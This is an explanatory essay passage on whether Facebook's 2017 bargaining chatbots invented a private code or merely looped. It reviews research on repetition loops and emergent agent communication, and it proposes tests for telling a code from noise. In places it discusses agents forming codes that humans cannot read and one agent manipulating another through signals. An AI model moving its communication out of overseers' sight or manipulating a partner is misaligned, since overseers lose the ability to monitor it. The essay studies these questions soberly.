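Pipis and colleagues traced one cause of repetition in an artificial task, where a small model had to find its way through a network of paths. At the main junction, the training examples took the correct path 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. If there are five paths and the model can't learn to tell which is correct, it splits the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%, so going back becomes the most likely single move. At low temperature, the model goes back again and again. They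 also found that adding one looping example per thousand to the training data was enough to make the probability of going back rise towards 1 as a loop continued.

A bargaining agent could face a similar imbalance. The right next word in a negotiation depends on the items, how much the agent values each one and everything the partner has written, whereas repeating "to me" requires only the last two words. A network that keeps its running summary of the conversation in 128 numbers might well learn the repetition better than the negotiation.

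Loops also tend to start when a model can't make progress. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 puzzles and long calculations that provoke loops. The share of looping responses ranged from 62% for one small open model to about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1. When models looped over whole sentences, they first restated the same content in different words and only later repeated themselves exactly. At that point, their uncertainty about the next word dropped almost to zero. The Facebook transcript also looks like an impasse, since Alice keeps making nearly the same statement, but twelve lines are too few to tell whether the impasse caused the loop or resulted from it.

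Most of this research concerns Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while Facebook's agents were much smaller recurrent networks. The research shows that repetition like Alice's is a common failure of text generators, but it can't show that Alice's repetition was a failure of this kind.

### What a low temperature does to a loop

A simple calculation shows how much Facebook's temperature setting could matter. Suppose that after each "to me" the agent has only two options, to write the pair again or to stop. If it repeats the pair with probability p, the average number of pairs in a run is

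1 / (1 − p).

With p = 0.8, the average run is 5 pairs long.

Lewis and colleagues sampled words at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. This is the same as squaring each probability and then rescaling them so that they add up to 1. The probability of another "to me" becomes

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94,

and the average run grows to 17 pairs. The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

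| Probability of repeating the pair | Average run at temperature 1 | Average run at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 82.0 |

A small change in the network can therefore have a large effect on the text. If training moves the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the average run at temperature 0.5 grows from about 6 pairs to 82. This may partly explain why the results were so sensitive to the settings.

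Unlike the two-option model, a real agent chooses among many words, which makes the effect stronger. If ten other words share the remaining 0.2 equally, the average run at temperature 0.5 is 161 pairs. The model also keeps p fixed, whereas Holtzman's and Xu's experiments suggest that it would rise during the run. Lewis and colleagues give the temperature for the agents they evaluated, but not specifically for the run that left English.

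Low temperature can't have caused the loop on its own, because the agents trained only to imitate people used the same temperature and wrote fluent English. Something first had to make another "to me" more likely than not. Reinforcement learning could have done so, and nothing in the reward penalized long messages.

The repetitions in the transcript vary much less in length than the simple model predicts. In the version that Nextgov reprinted from The Atlantic, Alice's four messages with "zero" or "0" all contain exactly eight "to me"s and then a stray "to", and both messages with "a ball" contain seven. With an average length of 17, no single length should have more than a 6% chance of occurring. A limit on message length might explain the stray "to", since those four messages all break off at 20 words, but it wouldn't explain why the other two stop at 18. Alternatively, the network may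 have given each word such a high probability that it produced almost the same text every time, as the models in Duan's experiments did once they were looping. Or the lengths may have carried information for Bob. But the lengths differ between the published versions, so the count is weak evidence.

### The comparison with Google Translate

On Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman called the transcript "strikingly reminiscent" of Google Translate's output when given certain kinds of nonsense. He described the bots' way of communicating as a "PR stunt built on an experimental accident".

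He and his readers had spent much of April 2017 collecting examples. In one, described in Language Log's *The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere* (2017), a reader drummed his fingers on the keyboard with the input language set to Thai. Google Translate returned two English sentences about sparks and spheres in the sky, and the second became the post's title. Repeated input gave equally odd results. In Language Log's *Electric sheep*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum notes that any number of repetitions of one pair of Thai characters from 18 to 24 came out as "This is how it is supposed to be", but the translation changed at 25.

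Liberman's explanation was that Google Translate, like Facebook's agents, was a recurrent network, a type of system prone to instability. He thought strange output was most likely when the input was very different from anything in the training data. The network has to produce something, so it produces text that resembles its training data but is unrelated to the input.

Something similar could happen between two chatbots. Once one writes an odd message, the other has to respond to text unlike any in the human dialogues, so its reply is likely to be odd too. The first chatbot then has to respond to that reply. This would explain how a small departure from English could grow within a single conversation.

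The comparison works less well for a habit that lasts through training. Google's network did not learn from the nonsense people typed into it, whereas Facebook's agents kept learning from their own conversations. After thousands of them, strings of "to me" were no longer unfamiliar input, and the agents could have learned to ignore or use them.

Google Translate also shows how readily people find a message in such output. The Forward reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori produced a warning about the end times and the return of Jesus. A Google spokesperson replied that nonsense input had generated nonsense. Alice's "Balls have zero to me" is much more relevant to its negotiation than the prophecy is to the word "dog". But Alice had learned all its words from people dividing books, hats and balls and could hardly write about anything else, so its mention of balls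 is weak evidence that the message was about balls in particular.

### Can a malfunction end in a deal?

The strongest evidence against a malfunction is the Facebook spokesperson's statement that conversations like this one sometimes ended in successful deals. If the messages were only noise, it is unclear how the two agents recorded the same division of the items.

However, a loop can take up only part of a message. Alice's lines begin with three or four words that vary a little, such as "balls have zero" or "balls have a ball", before the repetition starts. Most of Bob's contain "everything else" before the row of full stops. The opening words could have carried an offer while the rest was padding. A partner may still understand the useful part, as with the caption that trailed off into "table" in the translation game.

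The design of Facebook's agents would have made it easy for a partly broken message to work. The part of the network that recorded the deal gave every position in the finished dialogue a weight, then based its output on the weighted average. Training could have led it to put most of the weight on a phrase such as "everything else" and almost none on the repetition that followed.

The statement is also weak evidence against a malfunction without a figure for how often such deals happened. The agents that only imitated people reached a deal with each other 87.9% of the time. A similar rate would suggest that the drifting agents still understood each other fairly well, while a much lower one would suggest a breakdown. Even a high rate wouldn't be conclusive, because two agents can learn to make compatible choices without exchanging any information.

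The loop explanation accounts for the repeated "to me" and the rows of full stops, but not for the words in front of them. Alice's messages switch between "zero" and "a ball", and some of Bob's begin with "you" and others with "i". Those differences might be random, or they might be the part of the message that mattered. Testing the loop explanation directly would require the probabilities that the network gave to each successive "to me", which Facebook never published.

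## Could the repetition have been a shorthand?

The words that vary at the start of each message may have carried an offer. If the partner used that information, the lines were a shorthand, however odd they look. Two of the researchers, who could see conversations and deals that Facebook never published, described the lines roughly this way.

### What the researchers claimed

Batra told Fast Company that agents drift away from understandable language and "invent codewords for themselves". In his example, which Snopes quotes, a listener might take "the" said five times to mean that he wants five copies of an item. The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can’t Understand* includes another of his remarks from the interview, that a single token could stand for "a very complicated thought", and that people break ideas into simpler parts only because human cognition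 has limits.

These remarks describe two kinds of code. In a counting code, the number of repetitions represents a quantity, so an outsider could learn to read it. In a codebook, a word or string is an arbitrary label for a whole offer, and an outsider could learn its meaning only by watching what the partner does.

Lewis was more cautious. He told Snopes that "in some sense" the agents had a simple language they could use with each other but people found hard to understand. Kahn goes further. He translates Bob's line "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", and writes that the bots settled on a private language because it was the most efficient way to negotiate with another bot. He doesn't say where the translation comes from, and Batra had warned in 2017 that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's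 *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*).

The game's design gives the shorthand view some support. Because both agents had to record the same split, a phrase that the partner reliably understood as "three for me" would have led to more deals, and training would have reinforced its use.

Batra's example was hypothetical, though, and "the" doesn't occur in the transcript. The twelve lines contain only 13 different words, counting "zero" and "0" separately, and Bob and Alice share none of them. If both agents were counting, Bob counted in "i"s and Alice in "to me"s. They could have learned to do this, but it would be strange, because in Lewis and colleagues' published design each agent reads and writes with the same network.

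### Reading Bob's lines

Kahn's translation implies that Bob gets as many items as there are "i"s just before "everything else", and Alice gets the rest. The line he chose has five "i"s, two before "can" and three after it, so the translation works only if the first two don't count. Those two might be left over from a phrase such as "i can have".

The table applies the rule to all six of Bob's messages, using the version that Nextgov reprinted and leaving out the full stops.

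| Bob's message | Items for Bob under the rule | Items if every "i" counts |
|---|---|---|
| i can i i everything else | 2 | 3 |
| you i everything else | 1 | 1 |
| i i can i i i everything else | 3 | 5 |
| i | no clear offer | 1 |
| you i i i i i everything else | 5 | 5 |
| you i i i everything else | 3 | 3 |

The rule gives a usable number for five of the six lines, and none of those numbers is larger than the pile, which held five to seven items. This is the best evidence in the transcript for a counting code, but it isn't strong, because a program that kept repeating "i" and stopped at random would also produce mostly small numbers.

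The word "you" is harder to interpret. Three lines begin with it, and it could refer to the person who gets the counted items. If the pile held six items, "you i i i i i everything else" could mean five for Bob and one for Alice, or the reverse. Two agents that understood it differently would record conflicting deals.

It is also unclear who gets "everything else". Kahn gives it to Alice, but someone who read Bob's words as broken English might well give it to Bob. Alice keeps mentioning balls, so "You … i everything else" could mean that she can have the balls and he will take the rest. On this reading, the extra "i"s are a stutter and don't stand for a quantity. Bob's words fit this reading about as well as they fit Kahn's translation, though the two describe quite different deals.

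Even a clear number wouldn't settle a deal, because the agents had to record how many of each type went to whom. The pile in the human dialogue described earlier had three books, two hats and a ball. There are 24 ways to divide it, and six of them give Bob exactly three items. If Bob had the first player's values, with hats worth 3 points each and everything else worth 1, those three items could be worth anything from 3 to 7 points. Bob never names an item, whereas the listener in Batra's example knows which item the speaker means.

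Perhaps Bob was counting balls, the only item that either agent mentions. The fifth message would then require at least five balls in a pile of no more than seven items. That is possible, but nobody can check it without knowing what was in the pile.

The full stops are easier to judge. They make up more than two thirds of Bob's output, and in this version five of his six messages end with exactly 14 of them, whatever words come before. An ending that never changes can't help a partner tell one offer from another. The Mary Sue left the full stops out when it reprinted the first four lines, which makes Bob's messages look much more compact than they were.

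### Reading Alice's lines

Alice's messages don't fit a counting code. Her eight repetitions after "zero" are more than the largest possible pile. Her seven after "a ball" could be a count only if she wanted everything in a pile of seven, which is hard to reconcile with "a ball". Eight could instead be a number of points, since a deal can be worth up to 10, but this too would be a guess without knowing how many points each item was worth to Alice.

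Of the three messages by Alice that Lewis shows in his slides, only one matches the version in the press.

| Alice's message | "to me" in Nextgov's reprint | "to me" in Lewis's slides |
|---|---|---|
| First, "balls have zero" | 8, then a stray "to" | 9 |
| Second, "balls have a ball" | 7 | 7 |
| Third, "balls have a ball" | 7 | 5, then a stray "to" |

Alice's second and third messages are identical in the press version but not in the slides. Someone may have trimmed or retyped the lines to fit a slide, or the press version may be wrong.

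The opening words are more likely to contain a message. "Balls have zero to me" is close to "balls have zero value to me", which would be useful to tell a partner. But "balls have a ball to me" makes no sense read that way. Alternatively, "zero" and "a ball" could be amounts, so that Alice asks for no balls in her first message, one in the next two, and none in the last three. LaFrance's remark that Alice never budged would then be slightly wrong, because Alice would have asked for a ball and later given it up.

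If the openings do convey the offer, the repetition adds nothing to it, because in the press version the opening ("zero" or "a ball") fully determines how many times "to me" follows.

### Codes that agents did invent

Twelve lines of dialogue with no deal can't show whether these agents had a code, but other experiments show that agents can invent one. In his Facebook post during the uproar, Batra called the study of agents that invent languages a well-established sub-field with publications going back decades, Business Standard reports.

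*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), released three months before Facebook's paper, describes simulated agents that moved around a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and could send symbols from a set of 20, none of which had a meaning at the start. In the main experiments, the agents couldn't see one another, and each had its own randomly rotated view of the surface, so a direction such as "top left" would have been useless. The agents shared a single reward.

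During training, the agents came to use different symbols for landmark colours and for actions such as going to a place or looking at it. In larger groups, they also developed symbols for one another. They usually sent the symbol for "go to" first, because the listener could then set off towards the middle of the landmarks before learning which one to visit. When there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it, since everyone knew where to go. The average reward in tests was −0.392 with communication and −0.920 without it, which is good evidence that the symbols helped the agents complete their tasks.

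But Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded their agents for being brief and consistent. Each symbol an agent sent slightly reduced the reward. Using symbols that were already common increased it, which kept the vocabulary small and discouraged synonyms. The agents also earned reward for working out one another's goals. Facebook's reward had none of these features.

Batra also co-authored *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), which came out in the same month as the Facebook paper and used the same training algorithm, REINFORCE. One agent saw one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. The other had to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and receiving a one-symbol answer to each. The agents had no human language to start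 from.

When both agents could use 64 symbols, they succeeded with every object they had trained on, but mostly by ignoring the questions. The answering agent gave each object its own pairs of symbols. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1", for example, meant the filled red triangle. Batra's remark about complicated thoughts suggests this kind of codebook. But the agents had never agreed on labels for new combinations of colour, shape and style, so they identified both properties of those objects correctly only 25.6% of the time.

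Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, one for each property and one for each value, expecting a more orderly language. Success on new objects rose only to 38.5%, and the answers were still very hard to interpret because the meaning of the second symbol depended on the first. The language became readable only when the researchers allowed just four answer symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between questions. One question symbol then always meant "shape", for example, and a given answer to the colour question always meant "blue". Success on new objects reached 74.4%.

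These results show that a code can work perfectly and still make no sense when an outsider translates it word by word, so the failure of Kahn's rule doesn't rule out a shorthand. But anyone who explains the repetition as a codebook has to give up Kahn's translation, since in a codebook three "i"s need not mean three of anything. Almost any transcript would then fit the shorthand view, so only the agents' behaviour could confirm it.

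### Why a working code can be long and repetitive

Whatever these messages conveyed, they weren't a compressed form of English, though the word "shorthand" suggests something short. Kahn's English translation has eight words, the same number as Bob's line before the full stops. In the press version, Alice's messages run to 18 or 20 words, while people playing the same game averaged 7.6 words a turn.

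The repeated words may still have conveyed something. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), from the same Facebook laboratory, describes a simple game. A speaker network received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a string of symbols to a listener network, which had to identify the input. Some inputs came up far more often than others, as words do in a human language. The researchers analysed only pairs of networks that learned to get more than 99% of the inputs right, so these codes worked.

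Human languages tend to give common things short names, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. The networks did the opposite and used their longest messages for the most common inputs. With 40 distinct symbols available and a limit of 30 symbols per message, their messages averaged 29.40 symbols, weighted by how often each input occurred. The best possible code would have averaged 2.29 symbols, and common English words average 3.68 letters.

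The networks also repeated symbols much more often than they would have if they had put the same symbols in random order. In one example with five symbols, a message began with a 3 and three 4s and went on to a long run of 1s. A loop like Alice's is therefore compatible with a working code, which weakens the argument that such repetition must be a malfunction. The listener's accuracy shows that the message as a whole was enough, but not that each repeated symbol had a meaning.

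Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the listener. Before any training, speakers showed no preference for long messages. Untrained listeners, however, formed more distinct internal representations of the long, repetitive messages than of shorter codes, so those messages were easier to tell apart. The speaker had no reason to save effort and adapted to the listener. To test this explanation, the researchers added a charge for length to the quantity that training tries to make small:

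new loss = loss from wrong answers + α × message length

With α set at 0.5, the average message length fell from 29.40 symbols to 7.22, and common inputs got shorter messages. But fewer pairs learned the game, and training failed when the researchers raised α too far.

Penalizing the speaker for long messages didn't bring the code close to the shortest possible one in that setting. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) got near-optimal message lengths by making the speaker increasingly "lazy", avoiding long messages, and the listener "impatient", trying to guess the meaning as early as possible. They found that both changes were necessary. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) treats the episode as a leading example of how machine codes depart from human language when the pressures that shape human speech are missing.

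Similar incentives matter for large models already trained on English. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models on repeated games in which one player describes a picture for another to find. When the reward covered both success and message cost, the models shortened their messages to human partners by up to 41% over a game, while success rose by 15%. Training on either success or cost alone did not produce these short conventions. Facebook's agents were rewarded for the deal and not penalized for using more words, so there is little reason to expect that efficiency drove their drift.

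### Comparison with human shorthand

Research also supports Batra's comparison with human communities. When two people repeatedly describe the same abstract shapes to each other, they shorten a phrase such as "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" to "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this kind of agreement on how to describe something a conceptual pact. It is specific to the pair, so a newcomer may not understand it.

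Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. From their totals, people used about 21 words per round and the agents about 129, yet people succeeded slightly more often. To test whether partners had developed their own wording, the researchers created artificial pairs by matching rounds in which two different pairs described the same shape. Real human partners shared more vocabulary than the artificial pairs, and the gap grew as they played. The researchers detected no such difference for the GPT-5 agents, which used much the same long descriptions whoever their partner was. Two agents can therefore coordinate well and use similar wording without any private shorthand.

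Language models can produce a real shorthand if someone asks for one. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to invent a concise language for a set of ten pictures and use it to describe one of them to a receiver, which had to pick it out. When the pictures were flags and the descriptions were about ten characters long, the receiver chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of the same length. A receiver that didn't know about the invented language did markedly worse. GPT-4o also coined words such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" when it was limited to one word per description, even though it hadn't been told to invent anything.

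In that experiment the code was more compact than English, and knowing the code helped the receiver. Facebook published no comparable figures for its bargaining agents. The transcript comes from a single conversation, so nobody can tell whether the agents' messages grew shorter with practice, as human shorthand does.

### Would such a code be a language?

LaFrance compared the chatbots with twins who develop a private way of speaking. The comparison doesn't settle whether the repetition was a shorthand, because linguists disagree about whether twin speech is a language or only a babbling imitation of one, as she notes in the article that Nextgov reprinted.

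Liberman was content to use the word "language" loosely. In his full answers on Language Log, he points out that linguists accept sign languages as languages in the full sense. Most would deny that status to "body language", and Python is not a language in the way that Japanese is, yet people use the word for both. He doubted that the chatbots' system resembled a human language partly because it existed only as text, whereas human languages are basically spoken or signed, and writing came later.

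The experiments with invented codes suggest a more specific test, which is whether a system is compositional. In a compositional language, parts keep their meaning when speakers combine them in new ways, as "blue" does in "blue square" and "blue triangle". The symbols for actions and colours in Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment are fairly compositional, but Kottur's list of labels for whole objects is not. In the Facebook transcript, "zero" and "a ball" both follow "balls have", which might be a trace of structure but might equally be left over from the English that the agents learned first.

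Liberman accepted that the chatbots were apparently an example of communication procedures evolving through "random drift, social convergence, and optimizing selection". He thought this no more remarkable than a clockwork figure that plays a keyboard. He offered to bet a substantial sum that nothing directly descended from the chatbots' system would exist ten years later.

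## Which tests can tell a code from noise?

The deals that Facebook's spokesperson mentioned are weak evidence that the odd messages worked, because two agents can also agree out of habit.

### Agreement without communication

Facebook's blog post gives the example of a pile with two books, one hat and three balls. An agent can take up to two books, the hat or no hat, and up to three balls, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways to split the pile. If each agent recorded a split at random, the two records would match one time in 24, or about 4%. Deals much more frequent than that look like proof of communication.

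But agents that train together don't choose at random. Conflicting records score zero, so training reinforces any habit that makes the records match. Suppose both agents always give the balls to whoever wrote the first message and everything else to the other. Each can tell who went first, because the network's input marks every message as read or written. Their records would match every time, whatever the messages contained. If each agent followed this rule only 94% of the time, their records would still match in at least 88% of conversations, which is about the rate for the imitation agents that bargained in fluent English.

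The scores would be more revealing than the number of deals, but Facebook published none for the run that left English. A default split ignores what the items are worth to each agent. If both agents' values come from the same random process, any such split earns the pair 10 points between them on average, because one agent's expected value for its share plus the other's for the rest equals the value of one whole pile. In the tests by Lewis and colleagues, two imitation agents earned 10.9 points between them on average, even with failed negotiations counted as zero, and 12.4 when they reached a deal. To do clearly better than 10, the agents have to give items to whichever of them values those items more, which requires learning something about each other. A result barely above 10 would prove little, because they start with a small hint that an item worthless to one agent must be worth something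 to the other.

### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides communication into two parts that researchers can measure separately. Positive signalling means that a speaker's messages vary with what it has observed or what it is about to do. Positive listening means that a listener's behaviour changes when the message changes.

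Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal even when their partners aren't listening, although an agent has nothing to gain from sending information that its partner ignores. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged one symbol each and then chose an action. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that sending them carried no penalty and committed neither agent to an action. The payoffs changed every round, so neither agent could rely on its partner always doing the same thing.

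The researchers scored how closely each agent's message matched its own next action, with zero meaning no relation. In games with four actions, the score was 0.51, compared with 0.01 for random messages. In some of the smaller games, one agent's symbol clearly indicated its next move, and anyone reading the transcripts would have concluded that the two agents were coordinating.

In fact, the messages had almost no effect on the partner. When the researchers changed the message and recalculated the partner's choice, the choice barely changed in 97.9% of the four-action games. They also trained new pairs, replacing every message with a random symbol before the partner saw it. These symbols couldn't have helped either player, yet the score was 0.49, almost the same as before.

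The network's design caused this, because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. To choose actions well, those layers had to sort situations by the best action, and the message reflected that sorting. Even when the researchers left the message part untrained, the score was 0.43. With separate networks for messages and actions, it dropped to 0.12, and to 0.03 or less in games with two or eight actions.

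Facebook's agents had a similar design. Each agent used the network's summary of its private values both to write every word and to record the deal, so Alice's messages could have varied with its values even if Bob ignored them. However, Lowe's agents could see each other's payoffs, so their messages added little new information. Bob couldn't see Alice's values, so it had more to gain from using Alice's messages.

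### Six tests and their predictions

Researchers with access to the drifting agents could have run the tests in the table. The malfunction column assumes that the agents reach deals through a default and that their messages are noise. The shorthand column assumes that the whole message matters, including the repetition.

| Test | If the messages are a malfunction | If the messages are a shorthand |
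|---|---|---|
| Compare messages with private values | No relation, or one that the partner ignores | A clear relation |
| Swap in messages from other conversations | Much the same deals | Failed deals, or deals that suit the new message |
| Cut off the repeated tail | The same deals | Different or failed deals |
| Change one repetition count | No change, or an erratic one | A consistent change in the deal |
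| Pair agents from separate training runs | Depends on whether their defaults match | Far fewer deals |
| Train a decoder on the messages | No better than a guess from the pile alone | Correct predictions for new conversations |

All six tests can mislead, some of them badly.

### Do the messages vary with the values?

Mutual information is a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For an agent's private values v and its messages m, it is

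I = Σ p(v, m) × log₂ [ p(v, m) / (p(v) × p(m)) ],

where p(v, m) is how often a value and a message occur together, and p(v) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. The result is in bits, and one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Suppose balls are worthless to Alice in half of all conversations and worth something in the other half. Alice writes "to me" eight times when they are worthless and seven times otherwise. Each of these two combinations then has a probability of 0.5, whereas unrelated values and counts would produce each of them only 0.25 of the time. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the sum is

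0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.

Bob can therefore tell with certainty from the count whether balls are worthless to Alice. If Alice used the right count only 90% of the time, the figure would fall to 0.53 bits, and if the count were unrelated to whether she valued balls, it would be zero.

The published transcript isn't enough to calculate this figure, because an agent's values stay the same throughout a conversation. Alice's switch from "zero" to "a ball" must therefore have come from Bob's replies, the stage of the bargaining or chance. The test needs many conversations, with the agent's values varying between them.

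The test also has to separate the count from the opening words, because in the press version the opening words already determine the count. Researchers would have to compare messages that open the same way and check whether the count still carries any information.

Small samples inflate the score because they always contain some accidental pattern. In Lowe's games, even random messages scored slightly above zero, and the score rose with the number of possible messages and actions. To guard against this, researchers can pair each conversation's messages with the values from a different conversation and repeat the calculation, which shows how high a score chance alone produces.

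Finding no relation at all would be strong evidence against a code for values, though Alice might still be conveying something else, such as an offer. A clear relation would be weaker evidence for a code, because Lowe's agents produced such a relation by accident.

### Does the partner react?

The simplest way to test whether Bob uses Alice's messages is to delete them and see whether deals fail. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this test, because the unfamiliar input might make Bob fail even if it had never used the messages.

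A better method is to replace Alice's message with one that Alice wrote at the same stage of another conversation, about the same pile but with different values, so that the input still looks familiar to Bob. Researchers should compare Bob's choices within the same situation, because the best response to a message depends on the context. Bob might respond to "balls have zero" by taking the balls when it values them and by asking for something else when it doesn't. Averaged over many conversations, these reactions could cancel out and make Bob appear to ignore messages that it is using.

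Swapping messages can also break deals when the messages carry no information about values. Suppose the agents treat Alice's opening as a coin toss, so that "zero" leads both to record one fixed split and "a ball" leads both to record another. If Bob sees a swapped message while Alice sees the original, their records will conflict. Researchers can check for this by putting the swapped message into both agents' copies of the conversation. Agents that used the message only as a coin toss will still agree and earn as much as before on average. Agents that were exchanging information about values may still agree, but on deals that suit the wrong values, so their combined score should fall.

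A reaction alone doesn't show understanding. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement, because any change in behaviour counts, however useless. Lowe and colleagues therefore also recommend training agents from the start with and without a working channel. If pairs whose messages are always scrambled earn as many points as ordinary pairs, the ordinary pairs' messages probably weren't helping.

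Inspecting the network's weights cannot replace these experiments. In Lowe's agents, the weights on incoming messages were about as large as those on the payoffs, even though the messages hardly affected what the agents did.

### Which part of the message matters?

If Bob reacts to Alice's messages, the next test is whether it reacts to the opening words or to the string of "to me"s. Rita and colleagues ran a similar test in the game with 1,000 inputs, replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and checking whether the listener's answer changed. Ordinary agents had working codes, but only about 3.3 of the 29.6 symbols in their average message, or 11%, affected the answer.

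The informative symbols were at the very end, so cutting off the "repetitive tail" of those messages would have removed the content and kept the padding. With "lazy" speakers and "impatient" listeners, 60% of the symbols were informative, and these were at the beginning. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that Alice's content was in "balls have zero" just because English speakers notice those words. Facebook's agents read the whole dialogue in both directions before recording a deal, so useful words could have been anywhere in it.

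Replacing one symbol at a time can also miss content. If a speaker says the same thing three times for safety, changing any one copy has no effect, so all three look like padding. Researchers should therefore also cut the whole tail of the message, or swap it for the tail of another message to keep the length familiar to the listener.

Researchers could test the counting theory by keeping the opening fixed, varying the number of "to me"s from one to twelve and recording the deal each time. In a counting code, the deal should follow a regular pattern, such as changing by one ball per repetition. In a codebook, it might change abruptly at arbitrary points. If the repetition is just a loop, the deal should mostly stay the same. A deal that changes with the count wouldn't be enough to prove a code, since Google Translate's output also changed at certain numbers of repeated, meaningless characters.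 The changes would also have to fit Alice's goals in the negotiation.

Facebook's agents could probably make such distinctions, at least for small numbers. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, 2018) showed that the GRU, the type of recurrent network the agents used, can't keep an unlimited count, whereas a related type called the LSTM can. But an agent doesn't need an unlimited count to tell seven from eight.

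### Can a stranger understand it?

Researchers can also pair Alice with a Bob from a different training run, a method called cross-play. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use it as an easy check on whether agents might work with people, because agents that can't coordinate with partners trained separately by the same method are unlikely to coordinate with humans.

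A private code should fail this test. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, note that a code agents develop in training has meaning only for the agents that learned it together. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports some progress in communication between agents from separate training runs, but calls the problem "incredibly difficult".

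A default split can also fail when bots have unfamiliar partners. If one pair always gives the balls to the first speaker and another always gives them to the second, a mixed pair would record conflicting deals even if neither original pair used a code. Cross-play is therefore better at distinguishing private habits from shared ones than codes from noise.

Pairing an agent with a stranger is more useful for finding out how much English was left. All of Facebook's agents started by imitating the same human dialogues, so an agent frozen after that stage would make a good stranger. If Alice could still reach sensible deals with it, "balls have zero" probably kept something close to its English meaning. If she could do so only with Bob, the two had at least developed a private habit, and the swapping test would show whether that habit involved the messages.

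### Can another program read it?

Batra complained that nobody is bilingual in AI and human languages. Training a decoder can partly solve this problem. A decoder is a separate program that learns from many of the agents' messages to predict their private values or final deals, and is then tested on conversations that weren't in its training data. It can find patterns spread over a long message, where there are too many possible word strings to count one by one.

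The decoder must be compared with a baseline that sees everything except the messages, because a guess based on the pile of items alone may already be right quite often. Lowe and colleagues made this comparison by training small networks to predict an agent's action with and without its message. Adding the message barely improved the predictions, which explains why the agents' partners made so little use of it.

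Predicting a value is not the same as translating a message. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed matching an agent's message with a human phrase that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For the bargaining agents, this would mean collecting the situations in which Alice wrote "balls have zero" and finding what people wrote in similar ones. Facebook's human dialogues include the players' values, so the human data for this comparison already exist. The comparison would provide evidence for translations such as Kahn's.

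Like mutual information, a successful decoder shows only that the information is there. Bob might not use it.

### When agents signal something else

A pair of agents can pass several of these tests even when their symbols don't mean what people think they mean. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) describes a game in which two networks saw the same two photographs, each showing a different concept from a set of 463, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender knew which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target. The best pair succeeded essentially every time, although its symbols did not mean things like "beaver", as an observer might naturally suppose.

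Bouchacourt and Baroni compared how the networks represented the pictures internally. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement about which pictures resemble each other, the sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with their input, which was picture descriptions from an object-recognition network. The sender represented two photographs of avocados quite differently, although their input descriptions were very similar, and it represented a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically.

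The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise, which shows no object. The agents still picked the right image 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, which was meant to force them to use concepts. Agents from that version also succeeded with noise, 87% of the time. When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The agents seem to have compared low-level features of the two images, so a symbol meant something closer to "the one with more of this" than to the name of an object.

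These agents were communicating, since the receiver couldn't have found the target without the symbol, but people had misread what the symbol was about. They could misread Alice's "balls have zero" in the same way. The message might depend on whether Alice valued books more than hats, with "balls" left over from English. Researchers could check by changing one of Alice's private values at a time and seeing which changes alter the message. They could also give the agents a pile that contains no balls and see whether Alice still mentions them.

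A signal can also carry information and still hurt the agent that sends it. In a guessing game devised by Noukhovitch and colleagues, a receiver picked a point on a circle, but the sender and receiver had different targets. With one type of message, the receiver learned to find its own target almost perfectly even when the two targets were 120 or 150 degrees apart. This left the sender about 120 or 150 degrees from its target, when a random guess would have left it 90 degrees away on average. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation rather than communication. Bargaining agents also have partly opposed interests, so it matters whether both of them lose points when researchers scramble the messages. If only Bob does, Alice may have been giving away its position.

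### How far each result should shift belief

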